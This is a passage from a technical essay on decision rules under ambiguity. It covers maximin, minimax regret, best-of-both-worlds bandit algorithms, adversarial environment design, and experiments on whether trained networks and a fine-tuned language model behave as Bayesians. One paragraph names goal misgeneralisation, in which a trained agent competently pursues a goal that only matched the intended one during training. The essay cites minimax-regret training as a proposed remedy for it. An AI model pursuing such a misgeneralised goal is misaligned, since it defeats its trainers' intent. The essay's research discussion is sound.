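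The smooth model requires a full set of weights, which an agent with Knightian uncertainty doesn't have. It is also sensitive to the shape of φ, which the agent's evidence doesn't determine. In the trap bandit with φ(*x*) = −e^(−*ax*) and *a* = 0.1, the agent pulls the better arm only if it gives the risky world a weight below about 2.4%. With *a* = 1, the threshold drops to about one in 45,000.

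The model has the same problem with updating. Suppose an agent gives equal weights to an Ellsberg urn with no black balls and one with 60, and the dealer again announces that the ball drawn is not yellow. Let φ be the square root of the chance of winning. Before the announcement, bet B (black or yellow) scores 0.82 and bet A (red or yellow) scores 0.79, so the agent plans to choose B. After the announcement, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 1/4 and 3/4, so B scores 0.61 and A scores 0.68. The agent now wants to switch to A, just as an agent did when it conditioned each member of a credal set separately.

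### Learning from evidence of unknown quality

Minimax regret has one clear advantage over maximin because it gives the agent a reason to use evidence it doesn't fully trust. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, study someone who wants to know which of two equally likely states is true. She sees signals whose accuracy could be anywhere from 50%, which is useless, to 100%. Her penalty is the squared error of her final belief. Under maximin, the worst case is a useless signal, so she ignores the data and keeps her belief at 50%. Che and colleagues chose minimax regret to avoid this result.

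Her benchmark is now an oracle that knows the signal's accuracy. After one signal, she should move to 75%. The oracle is at 100% if the signal is perfect and at 50% if it is useless, so her squared distance from the oracle is 1/16 either way. If she ignored the signal and stayed at 50%, her squared distance could be as large as 1/4.

She remains sceptical for a long time. Two signals that agree take her only to about 79%, whereas someone who knew that each was 90% accurate would be at almost 99%. Che and colleagues prove that if the accuracy is fixed and above 50%, she eventually learns the truth, but her error after *n* signals shrinks like e^(−*C*√*n*), while the oracle's shrinks exponentially in *n*. She learns more slowly because she guards against signals that are barely informative. If Nature may choose a signal whose accuracy approaches 50% at a rate of 1/√*n* as the sample grows,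 her regret never goes to zero.

### Algorithms for both chance and an adversary

Bandit researchers have asked a similar question about algorithms. They usually measure regret against the best fixed arm in hindsight. If each arm's rewards come independently from a fixed distribution, the best algorithms' regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds *T*. The best possible growth is √*T* when an adversary sets the rewards. Over a million rounds, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000.

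For a long time, each setting had its own algorithms. UCB1, which pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, has logarithmic regret with random rewards, but its regret can grow in proportion to *T* against an adversary. Exp3, which always randomises, has regret of order √*T* against an adversary, but its standard version also has regret of that order with random rewards. In *The best of both worlds*, Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) asked whether one algorithm could match UCB1 on random rewards and Exp3 against an adversary, without the setting being specified in advance.

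Their algorithm first treats the rewards as random. With two arms, it pulls each half the time until one looks clearly better. It then mostly pulls that arm, but pulls the other in round *t* with probability τ/(2*t*), where τ is the length of the first phase. If the first phase lasted 1,000 rounds in a game of a million, the algorithm would pull the worse-looking arm about 3,500 more times. After every round it checks whether the gap between the arms still looks the same, and whether two different estimates of each arm's reward agree. If a check fails, it switches permanently to a version of Exp3.

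The checks must be loose enough that random rewards rarely fail them, and strict enough that an adversary who passes them can't do much harm. Bubeck and Slivkins call this a trade-off between attack and defence, and found it surprising that both conditions could hold at once. Their algorithm's regret grows with the square of log *T* when rewards are random, and with √*T* times some logarithmic factors against an adversary.

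Whether the extra logarithm was necessary depends on the definition of regret. Suppose that in each of 100 rounds, two arms each pay a dollar with probability 1/2, independently of each other. Every strategy earns 50 dollars on average, and so does each arm. Pseudo-regret compares the strategy with the arm that has the highest expected earnings, so it is zero. Expected regret compares the strategy with whichever arm earned more in that particular run. That arm earns about 52.8 dollars on average, so the expected regret is about 2.8 dollars.

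*An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (Auer and Chiang, 2016) shows how an adversary can exploit an algorithm that has logarithmic regret when rewards are stochastic. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1/2 and another gives 3/8 on average. An algorithm with logarithmic regret can try the second arm only a few times. If the game is divided into phases, each three times as long as the one before, there is at least one phase in which the algorithm tries the second arm only a handful of times. An adversary can raise that arm's average to 5/8 at the start of this phase. The algorithm has an appreciable chance of missing the change, in which case it loses 1/8 per round for a very long time.

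If the algorithm does detect that the second arm has improved, it can earn more than either fixed arm, because it pulled one early and the other late. On average these gains can make up for the losses, so low pseudo-regret remains possible. An adversary that observes the algorithm's choices can prevent the gains by lowering the second arm again as soon as the algorithm starts pulling it more often. Against such an adversary, expected regret can grow almost in proportion to *T* for any algorithm whose pseudo-regret with random rewards grows more slowly than the squared logarithm of *T*. Auer and Chiang also built an algorithm whose pseudo-regret grows logarithmically with random rewards and almost as slowly as √*T* against an adversary.

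A maximin guarantee requires only a bound on pseudo-regret, the weaker kind of regret, because the arm with the best guarantee is one of the fixed arms the algorithm is compared against. In the interval bandit, an algorithm whose pseudo-regret grows with √*T* therefore averages at least about 0.4 a round in a long game, and the lower bound of Auer and Chiang doesn't rule this out.

### Removing the switch

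Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, found an algorithm that is optimal in pseudo-regret in both settings, up to constant factors, and needs neither checks nor an irreversible switch. In each round it chooses the probabilities of the arms by balancing their estimated past losses against a term, based on the square roots of the probabilities, that discourages it from abandoning any arm. If two arms differ by Δ in average reward and the estimates are accurate, then with a typical setting the worse arm's probability in round *t* is about

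$$\frac{1}{(1+\Delta\sqrt{t})^{2}}.$$

For a gap Δ of 0.1, the probability of pulling the worse arm is about 0.8% in round 10,000 and 0.01% in round 1,000,000. The probabilities add up to roughly (ln *T*)/Δ² pulls of the worse arm. Each pull loses Δ, so the total loss is about (ln *T*)/Δ. If the worse arm starts to do better, its estimated deficit shrinks and the algorithm returns to it.

In Zimmert and Seldin's experiments with random rewards near one half, their algorithm did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling, the method that one of the Bayesian agents used in the trap bandit. They then built an environment in which the gap between the arms stayed fixed but the reward levels of both moved up and down. Thompson sampling's regret there grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds, while their algorithm's grew logarithmically, which makes the slight loss in the milder environment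 worth accepting.

*Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret* (Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm with a smaller regret bound for adversarial environments in which the best arm loses little. The bound is of order √(*KL*\*), where *K* is the number of arms and *L*\* is the best arm's total loss. Suppose there are two arms, and the better one loses a dollar in only 1% of a million rounds. Then √(*KL*\*) is about 141, while √(*KT*), where *T* is the number of rounds, is about 1,414. The algorithm adjusts to its own past losses, so it doesn't need to know *L*\* or *T* in advance, and its regret still grows only logarithmically when rewards are random.

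For the interval bandit, these algorithms come close to a complete answer. In the steady world where the arms yield 0.65 and 0.45, which the agent's point law did not fit, an agent that stayed on arm 2 would lose 200,000 relative to arm 1 over a million rounds. By the formula above, an algorithm of Zimmert and Seldin's type would lose about 70, without needing a law that describes this world. In a hostile world, it would still average about 0.4 per round.

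### Where this doesn't help

The bounds are much weaker for the trap bandit, because they assume rewards between 0 and 1 and grow with the range if it is wider. Rewards there run from about −1,000 to 1. Maximin never loses more than 0.4 a round. Even ignoring constant factors, the bound of √(2*T*) multiplied by the range falls below that only after about 12 million rounds, so it is useless in a game of 100 rounds.

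The two aims also conflict when an agent must experiment first and commit afterwards. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2018) studies learners that only have to name the best arm at the end. Against an adversary, trying all arms equally often gives the best error rate. With random rewards, a learner does better by concentrating on the close contenders, but an adversary could then exploit the arms it rarely tries. The paper proves that a learner that stays robust to an adversary can achieve the optimal rate on only some problems with random rewards.

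Exp3 is also measured against the best fixed arm in hindsight, whereas the infra-Bayesian benchmark is the maximin value. The examples of the traffic lights and the partner who copied the agent's last move showed that the best fixed arm can be a poor standard. The maximin value is a less demanding one, and an agent can sometimes reach it faster. In a repeated game where the agent sees its opponent's moves, Kosoy's regret bound for problems with a gap grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, while Exp3's grows with the square root.

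Kosoy and Pathak compare their work with another compromise, in which the adversary must be "smooth". It may choose any distribution that doesn't concentrate too much probability on a few outcomes, so it can't pick the single most damaging one each time. The permitted distributions form a credal set, and this restriction makes online learning as easy as learning from random data. The learner is judged against the best hypothesis in hindsight, which is a harder benchmark than the maximin value. But it knows the credal set from the start, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent has to learn which set it faces.

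## Which decision rule does a training process favour?

A designer who writes an agent's decision rule by hand can choose maximin, minimax regret or any other rule. A neural network's decision rule comes out of training instead, and it depends on which tasks the trainers use, how they score the results, and what the network does in situations that never came up in training.

### Average reward leads to a Bayesian

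Suppose trainers draw a task θ with probability *P*(θ), let the agent act in it for a fixed number of rounds, and add up its reward. They then clear the agent's memory and draw another task. Nobody tells the agent which task it faces, but it remembers what has happened since the task began and can act on that. If the training maximises average reward, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\theta^{\pi}}[U].$$

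This is a Bayesian's expected reward when the prior weights are the task frequencies, so the best policy for this kind of training is the Bayes-optimal policy for that prior.

The agent can reach that policy without ever calculating with Bayes' rule. Take a history *h* that several tasks could produce. Each task affects the average score at *h* in proportion to how often the trainers draw it and how often it then leads to *h*. (The agent's own choices add the same factor for every task, so they cancel.) Scaled to add up to one, these proportions are

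$$P(\theta\mid h)=\frac{P(\theta)\,P(h\mid\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta')\,P(h\mid\theta')},$$

which are the weights that Bayes' rule gives after *h*. The action with the best average result at *h* is the one a Bayesian would take. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe training episodes as samples that Bayes' rule has already filtered.

Suppose every training task is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent must predict the next flip. Among coins that land heads in seven of their first ten flips, two thirds land heads on the eleventh. A predictor that minimises its average logarithmic loss therefore assigns heads a probability of two thirds, as a Bayesian with a uniform prior would.

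The decision rule that training favours depends as much on the scoring as on the tasks. Ortega and colleagues show that if trainers reward the agent for matching an expert who knows the task, the optimum is Thompson sampling, not the Bayes-optimal policy. In the trap bandit, suppose 10% of worlds are risky and the agent knows which arm is better. The expert pulls the better arm in every safe world and avoids it in every risky one. An agent that imitates the expert will pull it on 90% of first turns, which loses 0.54 on average compared with always avoiding it. An agent trained on reward in a 100-round game would avoid it.

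All of this describes the optimum, which training may not reach and the network may be too small to represent. Ortega and colleagues also assume realizability, so the Bayesian guarantee holds only for tasks like those in the training distribution.

### Adding hostile tasks to the data

An agent trained on average reward learns to allow for hostile tasks at the rate they occur, so including some hostile tasks in its training does not teach it to assume the worst.

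In the trap bandit, a greedy Bayesian avoids the better arm if it thinks the chance of being in a risky world is above 4%, so a trained agent learns to avoid that arm once risky worlds make up more than 4% of its training tasks. With 30 risky worlds in every 1,000, pulling the better arm gains 0.1 a round on average, and the trained agent pulls it. With 50, pulling it loses 0.1 a round on average, and the agent avoids it in all 1,000 worlds, including the 950 safe ones. These figures ignore the value of exploring.

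The agent that trained on 50 risky worlds will take risks when the evidence is good enough, even though it looks like a maximin agent. Suppose a warning light comes on in 90% of risky worlds and 10% of safe ones. When the light is on, the chance that the world is risky rises from 5% to 32%, and the agent avoids the better arm. When the light is off, the chance falls to 0.6%, and the agent pulls that arm. A maximin agent that treats the two worlds as an unweighted union would ignore the light, because pulling the better arm is a mistake in a risky world whether the light is on or off.

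Hostile tasks can train an agent to maximise its worst-case payoff if they adapt to its current policy. Suppose an agent bets on balls from Ellsberg's urn, and every dealer in its training leaves out the black balls. The agent learns to bet on yellow, which is worth 60 dollars against those dealers but nothing against one who leaves out the yellow balls. Now suppose the dealer checks the agent's current policy before filling each urn, and leaves out yellow as soon as the agent favours it. No policy can then guarantee more than 30 dollars, which the agent gets by betting on red, the maximin choice.

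Trainers can also mix the two approaches. If a dealer of this kind sets up a share ε of the tasks and the rest come from a fixed distribution *P*, training favours the contamination rule. Trainers can therefore adjust the agent's caution by changing ε.

### Designing environments around the learner

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) shows how the choice of tasks corresponds to a decision rule. It starts with an environment that has free settings, such as a maze whose walls could be anywhere. A designer program picks the settings and may take the learner's current policy into account.

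If the designer picks every setting with equal probability, the method is domain randomisation. It corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats cases as equally probable when there is no reason to favour any. A designer that minimises the learner's reward corresponds to maximin, and one that maximises the learner's regret corresponds to minimax regret.

The table applies these three methods to the trap bandit. It assumes that the agent knows which arm is better and gains nothing from exploring, and that the designer and the agent have reached an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy.

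| How the designer picks worlds | Decision rule | Share of risky worlds | Chance of pulling the better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Insufficient reason | 50% | 0% |
| To minimise reward | Maximin | 4% or more | 0% |
| To maximise regret | Minimax regret | 4% | 4% |

The regret-maximising designer ends up at the share of risky worlds where both arms have the same average reward. With fewer risky worlds, the agent would always pull the arm with the higher average reward, and the designer could raise the agent's regret by showing more risky worlds.

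Almost any other decision rule would also correspond to some designer. Dennis and colleagues prove this for finite problems and deterministic policies, under two conditions. The rule must never prefer a policy whose best result is below another policy's worst, and it must rank two policies as equal if they are certain to get the same result. The proof constructs the designer from a complete ranking of the policies, so it gives trainers no practical way to build a designer for an arbitrary rule.

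### Why a hostile designer can teach nothing

A designer that minimises reward in mazes can simply wall off the goal. Every policy then scores zero, so the learner has nothing to learn from. The maximin decision rule has the same defect. In one of Dennis and colleagues' examples, one policy earns 0 in each of two environments, and another earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin picks the policy that always earns 0, because the other policy's worst case is −1.

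Their method, PAIRED, adds a second learner, the antagonist, which works with the designer. The antagonist and the main learner, the protagonist, both attempt each maze, and the designer's reward is the antagonist's reward minus the protagonist's. The designer gets nothing for an impossible maze because both learners fail. It gets the most reward for mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't, and if quicker solutions get more reward, it does best with the easiest such maze. As the protagonist improves, the designer has to find harder mazes.

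The protagonist's policy minimises its maximum regret if it is the best response to the designer and the antagonist, and they are together responding as well as possible to it. Dennis and colleagues note that learners that train against each other may never settle into this equilibrium.

Minimax regret can rule out policies that fail in an environment where success is possible. Suppose one policy succeeds in every such environment, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the range of rewards within either group. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap. Any policy that fails in one of these environments has a regret at least as large as the gap, so minimax regret never selects it.

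Averaging has no such property. In another of their examples, one policy earns 75 in each of five environments. Five rival policies average 80, but each fails in a different environment, for example by earning nothing there and 100 in the other four. No fixed mix of environments favours the steady policy, because at least one rival averages 80 or more under any mix. Without randomisation, minimax regret picks the steady policy, which is never more than 25 short of the best.

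Each method had 50 attempts at each human-designed test maze. PAIRED's agents solved one called Labyrinth 40% of the time and a harder one called Maze 18% of the time. Agents trained with the reward-minimising designer solved them 10% and 0% of the time, and those trained on random mazes solved neither. On a simulated hopping robot, a designer that could push the joints at full strength drove the reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's designer kept the task feasible.

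These results are better evidence about how the agents were trained than about the effects of a cautious decision rule. The reward-minimising designer produced weak agents largely because it gave them little to learn from, and a maximin agent with a fully trained policy might have done much better.

### Training on estimated regret

Calculating regret requires the best policy for each task, and trainers who had those policies would have little need to train an agent, so later methods estimate regret instead. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) repeats the guarantee that, at equilibrium and with suitable rewards, the learner can solve every solvable task, but this guarantee applies to true regret, not to estimates of it.

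*TRACED* (2025) describes two common substitutes for regret. Positive value loss measures how much better an episode turned out than the agent predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo replaces the unknown best reward with the highest reward the agent has earned on that task. Both can miss the most serious failures. If the agent has never solved a solvable maze and expects to fail, both measures are zero, although its true regret is as large as it can be. PAIRED can miss similar failures when the antagonist can't solve the maze either.

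*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead uses learnability, which favours tasks that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. If the agent solves a task with probability *p*, one such score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero for a task the agent always fails. Choosing tasks this way is sensible for teaching, but it loses the minimax-regret guarantee because the task with the greatest regret may never appear in training. An agent from training described as regret-based is therefore protected only against the failures that its trainers' estimate could detect.

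### When the data fit several rules

Perfect scores on every training task may not be enough to identify which rule an agent has learned. Ortega and colleagues give the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, which most people continue with 5. The polynomial *t*⁴ − 10*t*³ + 35*t*² − 49*t* + 24 also fits all four numbers, but continues with 29.

Decision rules can agree in the same way. *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs* (Galeazzi and Rich, 2025) gives three two-player games. The table shows what a player earns from each action if the other player chooses I or II. The players know nothing about each other and can't randomise.

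| Game | Action I earns | Action II earns | Maximin chooses | Minimax regret chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 3 or 0 | 2 or 2 | II | II |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 or 0 | 3 or 1 | II | II |
| Anti-coordination | 1 or 2 | 5 or 0 | I | II |

An agent trained only on the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma could have learned either maximin or minimax regret. It could also be a Bayesian that assigns a probability below two thirds to the other player choosing I. In the anti-coordination game, this Bayesian makes the same choice as maximin if that probability is below one third, and as minimax regret if it is above.

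The same ambiguity affects the agent that avoids the better arm after training on 10% risky worlds. It may be weighing the probabilities, assuming the worst case, or following a crude learned habit of avoiding whichever arm wins more often. If the trap's penalty dropped from 1,000 to 50 and the agent knew this, only a Bayesian would pull the better arm. Unless the penalty varies across training tasks, the training data fit a Bayesian and a maximin agent equally well.

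Average reward in training does not depend on what an agent does after histories that never occur there, and depends very little on what it does after rare ones. If a mistake lowers the reward by 9.6 in one task out of a million, correcting it raises the average by less than 0.00001. Ortega and colleagues note that behaviour in unfamiliar situations depends on how the network generalises, especially when a task runs longer than those in training.

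A related problem is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimax-regret training as a remedy. This makes sense, because a designer that looks for high regret will look for tasks where the wrong goal, or the wrong rule, makes the agent do much worse than it could, though it can find only tasks that its settings allow.

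### Letting decision rules compete

Galeazzi and Rich also simulated a population in which decision rules competed. They placed 200 agents on a grid of 400 randomly generated problems, with payoffs between 0 and 100. After every 50 rounds, the worst-performing 10% died and new agents replaced them. A rule's chance of being copied was proportional to the total payoff its users had earned, so selection, like ordinary training, was based on accumulated reward rather than the worst case.

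Each problem came with a credal set. The maximin and minimax-regret agents used the whole set, while each expected-utility agent used one distribution drawn from it at random. The researchers ran 100 simulations for each type of problem with three, five and seven actions.

In problems with only one agent, the outcome was drawn at random from a distribution in the credal set. Minimax regret usually took over when there were three actions, and expected utility when there were five or seven. Maximin did badly throughout. Expected-utility agents did better than maximin agents even though their beliefs were almost always somewhat wrong and the maximin agents' credal set always contained the true distribution. This is fairly direct evidence that selection can work against maximin when there is no adversary.

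The results changed when agents played each other. In random games with seven actions, expected utility was still the strongest rule, but maximin and minimax regret each survived in about 20% of runs. In coordination games, where the best reply to any action is to play the same action, either maximin or minimax regret always took over quickly.

Part of the reason was that agents with the same credal set and the same rule chose the same action, while expected-utility agents drew different beliefs and failed to match. But when Galeazzi and Rich gave all the expected-utility agents the same belief in each game, those agents still rarely survived, because they often coordinated on a worse outcome. For example, in one game they constructed, agents get a payoff of 11, 12 or 13 for matching on action I, II or III respectively, and between 0 and 2 for failing to match. Expected-utility agents who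 think action I is likely all choose it and get 11, while maximin agents choose II and get 12, and minimax-regret agents choose III and get 13.

Everyone gains by matching, so maximin's success here doesn't come from protecting agents against an adversary. That success also depends on which other decision rules are present. Galeazzi and Rich left out one version of regret minimisation because it usually acted like maximin, and the two would have supported each other like a single rule with twice as many agents. The expected-utility agents never learned from experience, so the simulations don't show how a Bayesian who updated on earlier games would have done.

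### Traders who learn too slowly

Markets select by moving wealth towards better predictors. Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, studies two traders in an idealised market who have the same information, patience and list of models. One updates by Bayes' rule. The other moves only a fraction α of the way from its old weights *m* towards the weights *B*(*m*) that Bayes' rule would give:

$$m_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,m_t+\alpha\,B(m_t).$$

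In Massari's example, one model puts the chance of an "up" state at 40% and the other puts it at 70%. The true chance is 50%, and α is 0.2. The Bayesian becomes nearly certain of the 40% model, which is closer to the truth. The slower trader never settles on either model. Its prediction is exactly 50% when it gives the 40% model a weight of two thirds, and most of the time its prediction stays between 40% and 60%. The Bayesian eventually loses all its wealth to the slower trader.

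This can happen only if some mixture of the models is more accurate than each of them and the trader updates slowly enough, which in this example means an α below two thirds. When one of the models is true, both traders learn it, and Massari proves that the Bayesian can never drive the slower trader out of the market. If both traders start with equal weights on the two models and have logarithmic utility, the ratio of the slower trader's consumption to the Bayesian's never falls below 1/32 of its starting value. This loss is limited, whereas the slower trader's advantage keeps growing when a mixture of the models is more accurate.

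A Bayesian could avoid this by considering every probability from 40% to 70%. Massari replies that this Bayesian would learn more slowly, and that if one of the two listed models were true, a slow updater that considered only those two would drive it out.

Both traders maximise expected utility rather than follow maximin. Updating slowly protects a trader against a bad list of models without requiring the trader to imagine an adversary. The result supports the infra-Bayesian worry about realizability but does not test the infra-Bayesian remedy.

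### Would capable agents become infra-Bayesian?

Readers once asked Matolcsi whether training would produce Bayesian agents rather than infra-Bayesian ones, if worst-case reasoning does worse without an adversary and training data contain little that is hostile. Matolcsi expected Kosoy to answer that full Bayesianism isn't an option because realizability fails in the real world. He also reported her guess that any sufficiently smart agent would be infra-Bayesian, though real systems would at best approximate the ideal.

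Matolcsi suspects that an infra-Bayesian agent would need impossibly detailed laws to do well, so neither ideal would be fully achievable, and he agrees that the theory may be needlessly paranoid. He also thinks the first dangerously capable AI systems may not be very coherent. He guesses that only the basic Bayesian insight, that an agent updates on evidence roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, will help people understand how such systems think.

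The argument from average reward doesn't refute Kosoy's conjecture. It identifies the best of all possible policies, but a network that can't carry out that policy will end up with another, which might well resemble a list of laws that describes some patterns and leaves the rest open. If trainers still score the network by average reward, training will favour caution about the open part only where caution raises that average. It is therefore more plausible that capable agents will have incomplete hypotheses than that they will assume Murphy controls whatever those hypotheses leave open, unless their trainers keep choosing tasks to lower their reward.

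## What rules have trained systems been found to follow?

Experiments on trained networks test parts of this argument, but their results support claims of very different strength. A network may match a decision rule's outputs on the tested cases. It may also keep following the rule on new kinds of cases, or compute the rule internally by forming something like beliefs and using them to choose. A lookup table could match the rule on every tested case but fail on new ones, and a shortcut that usually agrees with the rule could match it on many new cases without computing it.

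### Recurrent networks and the Bayes-optimal agent

In theory, training on average reward favours a Bayes-optimal agent. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether real networks become Bayes-optimal. They trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from each step to the next, on 14 small tasks whose best solutions they could calculate. Ten of the tasks were predictions, such as guessing the next flip of a coin of unknown bias, and four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps and used a new coin or bandit drawn from a fixed distribution.

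The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents. This held for ten separately trained networks per task, over 500 episodes. The networks also handled episodes of 30 steps after training on episodes of only 20. This is modest generalisation, since the coins and bandits still came from the same distribution as in training.

Mikulik and colleagues compared the two agents' internal computations by training a small network to translate one agent's memory state into a state of the other. They checked whether the translated state led to the same output. Translating the trained network's states into the Bayesian agent's worked very well. The reverse often didn't, probably because the trained network stores more information than the task requires. For example, the Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because its state depends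 only on the counts, but the trained network may be in two different states.

Similar internal states are weaker evidence than they seem, because in the bandit tasks the translator often converted the states of untrained networks about as accurately. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to retain a distinct trace of all its past inputs, and the translator can presumably compute the counts from that trace itself. The match in outputs after translation is more convincing evidence.

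These results don't distinguish a Bayesian agent from an infra-Bayesian one. Every task had a fixed distribution that training could reveal, so none involved Knightian uncertainty. An infra-Bayesian agent with only point laws, correctly weighted, would have given the same answers.

### Changing the experience to change the rule

Several of the same researchers then tried to train agents that were not Bayes-optimal, in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022). This is the closest anyone has come to training a network to follow a rule like maximin. They kept the learning algorithm but changed how the training experience was generated, with one change for risk (known odds) and another for ambiguity (unknown odds).

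In the risk experiment, the network chooses between two urns of ten marbles each and receives one marble from the urn it picks. A green marble is worth 1, a red one −1 and a white one 0. All the marbles in the left urn have the same colour, the right urn holds a random mixture, and the network sees the contents of both. The program then interferes with the draw:

1. It draws several candidate marbles from the chosen urn.
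2. It looks up the value that the network currently assigns to each candidate.
3. It picks one candidate at random, with odds that depend on those values.

If *T*(*o*) is the true chance of outcome *o* and *V*(*o*) is the network's own estimate of its value, the altered chance is

$$\rho(o)=\frac{T(o)\,e^{\beta V(o)}}{\sum_{o'}T(o')\,e^{\beta V(o')}}.$$

A negative β makes bad outcomes more common than the urn's contents imply. If β is −1 and the right urn holds five green and five red marbles, then with many candidates a green marble comes up only about 12% of the time, so the network learns to value this urn at −0.76 instead of 0. At the same β, a right urn with only red and green marbles needs nine green ones to beat an urn of white marbles. In tests, networks trained with β = −1 usually chose a left urn full of white marbles. Those trained with β = 0 were close to risk-neutral, and those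 trained with a positive β were risk-seeking.

This resembles a game against Murphy, because the environment reacts to the agent's valuation. When β is negative, the resemblance is also mathematical, because the altered distribution is the worst one within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) of the true odds. The network therefore values each urn as a maximin agent would if its credal set contained all the odds within that divergence.

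But the network has seen the urn's contents. An infra-Bayesian agent that trusted what it saw would use a single probability distribution, value the even mixture at 0, and be indifferent between it and the white urn. The manipulation trains the network to distrust known odds, which is not part of the infra-Bayesian rule.

### Learning what disagreement means

In the ambiguity experiment, Grau-Moya and colleagues train 20 networks separately on urns of red, green and white marbles. The networks learn to give such urns similar values. When the researchers add marbles of a new colour, the networks' estimates diverge, and the gap grows with the number of new marbles. The spread of the estimates therefore signals that an urn is unfamiliar.

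Next, the researchers freeze these 20 networks and train another network to make the choice. Its only inputs are the average and spread of the 20 estimates for each urn. Its training includes blue marbles, which were not in the 20 networks' training data. A blue marble is worth −1, 0, 1 or 2, depending on the run.

The test used yellow marbles, which were new to every network. As the number of yellow marbles in one urn rose, the chooser increasingly preferred that urn if blue marbles had been good, and the safe white urn if blue marbles had been bad. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested all 66 possible mixtures of red, green and yellow, with five trained agents and 100 orderings of the marbles, or 33,000 decisions for each condition.

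The effect also appeared in a simulated room with 20 scattered marbles. Agents that had met bad blue marbles picked up fewer of the novel grey ones than agents that had met good blue ones. This caution lost them some reward even though nothing in the room was hostile, because steering around grey marbles as well as red made the familiar green ones harder to reach, and they collected slightly fewer of them.

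Grau-Moya and colleagues define ambiguity aversion with the maximin formula. The trained chooser behaves somewhat like a maximin agent whose credal set is the 20 networks. But it was trained to maximise average reward, not worst-case reward, and in its experience disagreement among the networks went together with marbles that each lowered its reward by 1. A Bayesian who had found that unfamiliar colours are usually bad would avoid yellow marbles too. The same training produces the opposite attitude when unfamiliar colours have been good, whereas a maximin agent that thought a yellow marble might be worth −1 would stay cautious.

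The marble experiments also did not change the winning colour, a check that the paper itself explains and that Ellsberg's experiments included. Green was always good and red always bad, so a single prior under which yellow is bad accounts for the cautious choices. The experiments did not test the infra-Bayesian update either. The result shows that training can make a system respond cautiously to unfamiliar things, and that the direction of the response depends on what unfamiliar things were like during training.

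### Teaching a language model with a Bayesian's answers

The most detailed study of a language model's decision rule is *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, autumn 2026). It examined models that Qiu and colleagues (2025) had trained for *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

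In the task, a model recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user gives each feature a hidden weight. After every round, the model sees which flight the user preferred. An ideal Bayesian assistant starts with a probability for every combination of weights, updates these probabilities after each choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected value. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes how language models without special training often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

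Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, on a Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, and another on the flights users preferred. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the two copies.

| Measure | Trained on the Bayesian's answers | Trained on the true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the same flight as the Bayesian (chance is 33%) | 84% | 69% |
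| Responds correctly to an inserted belief (chance is about 50%) | 77% | 52% |
| Agreement with the Bayesian when a formula chooses from the model's decoded beliefs | 86% | 78% |

The first row concerns outputs. Training on the Bayesian's answers works better than training on the true answers, even though the Bayesian is sometimes wrong. With unlimited data, a model trained to give accurate probabilities for the true answers should also end up matching the Bayesian. With limited data, the true answers are a noisy training signal, because a user's first choices often don't reveal which flight that user will want next. The Bayesian's answers are easier to learn from because they are the best guesses from the evidence the model has seen.

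Tsvilodub and colleagues then reordered the early rounds, which made no significant difference to either trained model, as Bayes' rule requires. When they made three of the user's choices random, both models agreed less with the Bayesian. Qiu and colleagues also report that the skill transfers to new domains, which is a stronger kind of generalisation than handling reordered or noisier flight data.

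The other two rows concern internal computation. Linear decoders could recover approximate beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models. To test whether the models use these beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues overwrote part of the internal state with a typical state for a different preference. The model that learned from the Bayesian usually changed its recommendation when the new belief called for a different one, and otherwise kept it. The model that learned from the true answers responded at close to chance, so its decoded beliefs seem to have had little effect on its recommendations.

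For the last row, the researchers replaced the final step of each model's computation with the explicit formula for expected value, applied to the model's decoded beliefs. This added only two points for the model taught by the Bayesian, which already used its beliefs about as well as the formula could. It added nine for the other model, whose beliefs contained information that its recommendations did not use.

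These results come closer than most to showing that a network computes a Bayesian choice, but the match is partial. Editing one position in one layer had no effect, so the researchers had to alter 33 positions across eight layers. When they restricted information flow so that the model could only pass a belief from one round to the next, agreement fell from 84% to 56%. It fell only to 68% under a restriction that let the model gather evidence from all the rounds at once. The model therefore seems to pool the whole history instead of keeping a running belief.

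### Close to Bayes' rule, but not exactly

A network learns in context when it adapts to the examples in its input without any change to its weights. The flight models do this within each conversation. If in-context learning is exactly Bayesian, it must pass certain tests that researchers can run without knowing the network's prior.

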